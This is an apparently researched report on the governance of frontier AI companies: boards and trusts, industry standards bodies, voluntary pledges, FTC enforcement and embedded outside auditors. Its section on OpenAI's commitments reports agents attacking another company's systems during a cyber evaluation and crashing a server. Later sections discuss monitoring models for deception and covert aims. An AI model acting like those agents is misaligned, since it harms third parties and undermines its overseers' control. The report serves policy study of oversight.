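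The trust is also not known to have blocked any decision by Anthropic's management. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to work on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks. Directors may plausibly behave differently because they know the trust can remove them, even if it never does, but outsiders could not easily distinguish this influence from inactivity.

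Mowshowitz thinks the trust resembles a good-governance body more than an AI safety body. Its membership partly supports this. Of the four trustees in October, one ran a health charity, one ran a national security think tank, one had led the Federal Reserve, and one studied physics at Harvard. But the original five included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. He joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

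### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary that ran the business. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Other investors also pressed the directors. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

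Fortune lists safety concerns as part of the reported motive for the dismissal, but an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to safety. We can therefore learn little from the episode about whether a board would stop a dangerous model, and much more about whether directors can carry out any unpopular decision. The directors had the legal power they needed, but the staff could leave together for a company that wanted to hire them, which would have left the directors in control of very little.

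People have drawn opposite lessons from this. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that a board also needs support from staff inside the company. He proposes giving a developer's internal safety teams their own budget and protection against dismissal, much as American law protects the leaders of the Federal Reserve. He reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the old board did. Fried, a critic quoted in Fortune, worries instead about mission-driven directors who are hard to remove. His example is the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which he says could act regardless of the damage to its parent company, Unilever.

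OpenAI's case doesn't fit either complaint neatly. Its directors were gone within days, even though they were legally hard to remove. Anthropic's trust could face a similar staff revolt, since its legal rights would not stop employees from leaving. A board might do better if it gave staff detailed reasons they could check, especially about a danger they already took seriously.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

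OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and in October 2025 OpenAI adopted a different plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation and took a 26 per cent stake in it.

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI's corporation. It can also remove them. The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue new shares that would vote on directors. Only the Foundation's own board can give up the special shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar set of conditions from Delaware contain these terms.

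The agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. In the invented example where a delay costs a developer $300 million in profit, Anthropic's directors may weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not count it as a loss to stockholders. They could still take the loss into account by arguing that revenue serves the mission because it pays for safety research. Anthropic made a similar argument about its own business in 2023.

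The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has more direct power than Anthropic's trust. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the corporation is supposed to give the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not serve on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

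Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so in effect they supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To address this conflict, the agreements provide for annual training on the two sets of duties and require at least two directors, including Kolter, to serve only the Foundation. The appointment of Christiano, a nonvoting observer on the corporation's board, appears to meet that requirement.

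The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's structure on the public's behalf, while Anthropic's structure has no such outside enforcer. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a state statute. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its rights over directors. Either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone. The company itself and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can enforce Anthropic's trust, according to Morley and colleagues' 2023 account.

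This arrangement is strong for a corporate promise, but it depends on charity law. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed them not to object to the restructuring. They would not have that leverage over a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

### Who decides on a release

Neither the trust nor the Foundation makes the routine decision to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides, though the Safety and Security Committee can intervene. Caputo pointed out in 2024 that the chief executive also appointed the advisory group's members, after consulting the board, and that the board relied on the group for its information. If the committee hears about a danger only through people the chief executive chose, it may not know when to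 intervene.

It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. The company said in 2023 that it expected its board to make "the decisions of consequence", but Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

### Whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments

OpenAI's committee has used its authority. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for two delays to model releases and had caused others by requesting more data before a final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Nobody outside knows how long the delays were or what the committee was worried about, but no one has shown that Anthropic's trust has done as much.

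Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates critical of the restructuring, reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September. It judged the company compliant on five, including the Foundation's control of the board and the committee's power to halt releases. It found potential breaches of three: the duties to consider only the mission and to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It presumed compliance on eight more because there was no public evidence either way. The contract that should contain the committee's right of approval is also not public.

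The campaign's main evidence on the mission duty is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious behaviour by agents back to the evaluation but advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. On July 4, agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI patched the server and was running cyber evaluations again three days later. These events do not prove that anyone put profit ahead of safety, since people also misjudge danger for other reasons. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

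The power to halt releases would not have helped here, because the harm came from testing before release. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could have asked for changes to the tests. But its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The critics reasonably think this poorly describes a body that can stop a release.

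OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" and said that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August it announced new safeguards, a slower pace of training and an update to its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its release decisions. It had not revised that framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. In May 2026 it had published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models it releases. SB 53's penalties apply to the newer framework, so enforcing the older framework's broader promises depends more on the Foundation and the attorneys general.

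OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, could put further pressure on the arrangement. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's control over directors and the committee's right of approval will continue after the sale. OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general before making material changes to either. This would give the attorney general time to object or go to court, but the memorandum does not expressly grant a veto.

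## Industry standards bodies and voluntary pledges

A trust or foundation restrains only the company it controls, so a cautious developer can still lose business to a less cautious rival. An industry standards body can hold several competitors to the same rules. American stockbrokers, nuclear utilities and chemical makers have tried this, with very different results, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to try it for AI.

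### How an industry body disciplines its members

Companies often form standards bodies after a disaster, because the public and legislators rarely distinguish the firm at fault from its competitors. Each firm then has a reason to care how the others behave. The members agree on shared rules and let inspectors check that everyone follows them, since otherwise a careless firm could benefit from the group's reputation without following the rules. Inspectors on loan from other members know where to find problems, and some executives would rather pay a fine than look incompetent in front of their peers.

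If embarrassment fails, the body can expel the offender. But a firm that can do business just as well outside has little to fear from expulsion. The threat usually works only if someone else penalizes non-members, such as a regulator that forbids them to trade or an insurer that refuses to cover them.

In the earlier invented example, adopting the safety measure left the firm $150 million worse off even if its rivals delayed too. A member that breaks the rule saves that sum and can also take business from the members that are waiting, so expulsion has to cost it more than both gains together.

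### Brokers, reactors and chemical plants

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has the strongest powers of the three precedents. It writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines their firms, and can fine, suspend or bar them. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

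The brokerage industry funds FINRA. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board to limit the industry's influence. They add that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests shift and pull the board away from public priorities.

FINRA's power to expel also depends on the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that Congress probably cannot let a private body put a firm out of business without government review. A voluntary association could expel a member without a regulator's review, but the member could stay in business.

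Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. INPO also shares the grades with the industry's mutual insurer, which takes them into account when it sets premiums for damage to a plant.

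*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how this worked at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility a scathing assessment of its leadership, and within months the utility's president resigned and its chairman retired early. Peer pressure forced out executives whom a regulator might have struggled to remove, but only after the regulator had closed their plant.

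American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980. The regulator also became stricter in those years, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body. Most utilities were local monopolies, so they could teach each other how to run reactors safely without losing customers. Frontier AI developers do compete, and one that explains its safety methods to a rival may also reveal how it trains its models.

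The American chemical industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but they assessed their own progress, and at first no regulator or insurer backed the programme. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, though it did not do so in the programme's first decade.

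Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed 3,606 facilities owned by 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that federal law requires factories to report. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every facility with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Because emissions were falling across the whole industry, members' reductions looked like evidence that the program worked unless they were compared with those of non-members.

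In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study of the same period, 1988 to 2001, they found that membership cut accidents by more than half. One plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest, but did not make them take account of harm to others.

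In 2005 the association replaced self-assessment with a requirement that outside auditors certify each member's management system, and it began to publish measures of individual companies' performance. The studies above use data from before this change, so they are evidence against self-assessment but provide little evidence about certification. To be certified, a company has to show only that it has suitable procedures, not that it pollutes less. It also chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that arises when AI developers hire auditors.

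### From the Seoul commitments to a Standards Authority

AI developers made their first large joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, eventually agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Longterm Wiki. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

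The commitments did not provide for inspections or penalties. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so about two in five signatories had not published one, although this was the easiest commitment to check. Still, several developers wrote their first framework to meet the pledge's deadline, and California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

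Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed something closer to FINRA on July 14, 2026. Developers would submit models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

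The compulsory second stage would have attached consequences to refusal, but it needed the government's involvement. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, then let the order stall. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

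In September the three companies were planning to do so without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported. Their tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out pledges they have already made
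- accredit auditors.

These functions could fix some weaknesses. The Seoul signatories, for example, each chose their own risk thresholds. A shared definition of an incident would also make developers' disclosures comparable. But accreditation gives the Authority power over auditors, not developers.

The working group has not agreed on whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources and want to add further tests. The Authority and CAISI might duplicate each other's work. They might also reach different results, and a developer would then be tempted to cite whichever it preferred.

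Membership is also unsettled. The Authority would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation. The planners don't expect the first round to cover Meta or most developers of open models (models anyone can download). It could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The first round would therefore apply mainly to the three founders, who asked for the rules.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies hoped to launch the Authority by early 2027, but that as of late September no one had set out its enforcement powers. The companies were still discussing possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. One possible scientific adviser was Paul Christiano of OpenAI's foundation, who also advises CAISI and so would have ties to both OpenAI and the government's testers.

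Without a regulator behind it, the Authority would at first resemble the early Responsible Care more than FINRA. It could still gain some power from other institutions. For example, if Illinois accepted only Authority-accredited auditors for the annual audits under its new law, developers would have to take the Authority's standards seriously. Insurers could create the same pressure through their premiums, as they do for INPO.

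To make a standards body independent by design, Nguyen and colleagues want funders outside the industry to pay for the rules that define "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. They would also tie the developers' funding to a promise of several years' access to their models, including those used only internally. At present, developers grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A body that depends on such permission may hesitate to publish a finding that could lose it access to the next model.

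### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a separate pledge at the White House on September 29, 2026. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the press mostly calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start'* that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to the pledge, but neither company signed.

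The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. It gave no dates for them. On December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force:

| Layer | Purpose | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
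| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But a company can meet every deadline while learning very little about its models. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside evaluators working inside their companies by November,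 so the auditor deadline probably requires more of the other signatories.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The task force cannot create one by itself because it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that wants government contracts or worries about export controls may take the warning seriously, but that pressure depends on the administration's continuing interest, and officials can apply it unevenly.

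Reactions to the accord differed on whether it should lead to a law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The signatories left the question open, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

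### Whether pledges survive competition

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was for some time the best-known pledge by a single developer. The policy led Anthropic to add stronger security and filters against biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's capability thresholds.

When Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that pausing unilaterally would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests had been too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold, that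 governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without help.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself against. It also says it would delay development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions hold.

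Anthropic's reasons have some merit, since society gains little from one firm's delay if its rivals release equally dangerous models in the meantime. But the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise was meant to hold even when keeping it became expensive. Outsiders could rely on Anthropic to buy filters under the pledge, but not to pause.

Other developers have written similar exit clauses into their policies or abandoned older promises. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several developers adopt such clauses, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules at once. In 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

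The accord is limited, although a joint pledge should be harder to abandon than a promise by one company. It commits all six signatories to auditors and committees, which cost little compared with a delay, but none of them has to hold back a dangerous model. It also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer.

### When breaking a promise is illegal

A voluntary pledge can become legally enforceable once a company advertises it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A developer that says an outside auditor checks its models, when none does, could therefore break the law even if no law requires an auditor.

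The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it seeks an order that binds the company's future conduct, then seeks penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and seven years later it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating it.

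In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

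The wording of a pledge affects how useful it is to the FTC. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord says its controls will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and each company declares itself committed to those controls. A lawyer could argue that these are promises to consumers. A pledge to "hire an external auditor by December 31" would be much easier to enforce than a pledge to have "robust" controls, and a company that only "will aim" to convene a committee has promised very little.

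Consumer protection law has gaps even where a promise is clear. It protects people who might choose a product because of what the company said, but a bystander harmed by an escaped model made no such choice. The FTC might cover more of these cases by pursuing "unfair" practices that cause substantial injury, but it would have to show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits did not outweigh it. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did, and then nobody can say that it misled customers about its future conduct. Strict enforcement may also encourage developers to promise less, unless a statute such as SB 53 requires them to publish a framework.

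Political control of the FTC is another uncertainty. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to chair the FTC in 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force that manages the accord. He may therefore know the companies' promises unusually well, but he has an interest in the accord's success. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC.

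### Rules that shut out rivals

Companies that write safety rules can write them to suit themselves. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1982, an executive of the leading manufacturer of boiler safety devices helped run the committee that interpreted an engineering society's code for those devices. He helped draft a letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. The court held the society liable under antitrust law.

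In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Cohere sells competing models, so it has a commercial reason to object, but expensive tests do burden small companies more. If evaluating a model cost $10 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it, while one with $200 million would spend 5 per cent.

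A standard that required developers to monitor how people use a model, and to withdraw it if necessary, would in effect ban open release. That would benefit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are closed, but the requirement might also be right for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Outsiders can't tell from the rule's text alone whether it was motivated by safety or commercial advantage, so they need to see the evidence behind it and who voted for it.

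Incumbents can also make rules too weak. Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect, according to people who spoke to Politico, and Huang helped gather support for it among the other executives. Opposition from these two men had reportedly stalled the government-backed body. The accord has no penalties and does not require approval before release. A group of competitors might set light duties for themselves and high barriers to entry for everyone else.

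Antitrust law discourages the worst abuses, but it can also make companies nervous about legitimate cooperation, such as agreeing to delay a release. A better-designed standards body would need less correction by the courts. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about climate standards, proposes that such bodies disclose their funding, explain how they dealt with each objection to a draft rule, and keep industry out of the selection of non-industry representatives. By contrast, the Authority's planners have been discussing candidates for its chair, chief executive and scientific advisers in a working group set up by three of the companies it would oversee.

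## Outside auditors and who pays them

The planned Standards Authority would accredit auditors, and the White House accord gives its signatories until December 31, 2026 to hire them. Neither plan specifies what an auditor may see at a developer or what it may publish. Each auditor has to negotiate those terms with each developer, and they vary widely.

An auditor can't halt a release or dismiss a director. Its findings matter only if they reach someone who can, such as a board committee, a regulator or a large customer, and who has reason to believe them.

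### An audit from start to finish

The law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to hire an auditor for their accounts. AI developers have so far mostly brought in auditors voluntarily, although Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR completed an unusually deep audit of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models help to build their successors might improve them faster than anyone can check them. The audit took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff about eleven weeks, ending in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of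 its models.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

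Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's draft. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company kept the main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

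The audit still revealed that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about the speed-up from AI. Its public report in August had put the speed-up at less than twofold. In the private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

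The audit did not oblige anyone to act on its findings. Anthropic's directors could respond, or the trust that elects most of them could press them to. The most visible effect was outside the company. The findings worried people in the field, and some called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Working inside the developer

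Earlier auditors mostly tested finished models from outside. In June, for example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an online connection. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version it called "railfree", and access to the model's written reasoning. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Such tests come too late to catch some of the worst problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Whether it succeeds depends partly on how the company monitors it and how staff respond to warnings, and an outsider can't test either through an online connection. Apollo, which specialises in testing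 whether models deceive their developers, wants embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

Anthropic has come closest to this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR in October, and six METR staff have it. Sam Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September, and in November the company announced pilots with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these pilots.

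| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts |
| Developer's rights over the report | Can require narrow redactions, but cannot veto | Can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
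| What the auditor can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

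The rules about conversations could matter as much as the rules about documents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an employee said that monitoring had been off during a training run, Apollo would need to find records of it or ask the company to confirm it. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward.

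Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise.

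The four pilots also differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. It will publish some findings, but its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

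Transluce may study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish the results, even though the Hugging Face attack came out of internal testing. But its full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation. An unredacted report from outsiders could make that committee much more effective, even if the public never reads it.

Evaluators have tried to stop developers from bargaining them down one at a time. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard is a checklist of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, covering matters such as access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under at OpenAI. No one enforces the standard, so it works mainly by showing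 readers which conditions a developer declined to meet. Evaluators could also refuse to work below the minimum, but a developer could then hire a less strict evaluator. The forum also published the September open letter on embedding evaluators.

### What METR's October review could establish

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. According to the report, the models were probably not very good at acting covertly, the misalignment Anthropic knew about was unlikely to do much harm, and severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong.

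METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. They read only the internal version of the report and had none of the employee-like access announced five days earlier, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

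Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

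METR's review is useful even though its main conclusion matches Anthropic's. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this. Outsiders also could not have compared the public and private versions without METR.

But the reviewers could not establish whether the report was complete. They were reading the developer's own account, so they would not have known about a failed test that nobody wrote up. Employee-like access would help, since an auditor could search the records and talk to staff. It would not solve the harder problem that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect a model's hidden aims. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one.

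Audits are better at catching ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, that relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used a model. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to support much of a conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

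### When the developer chooses the auditor

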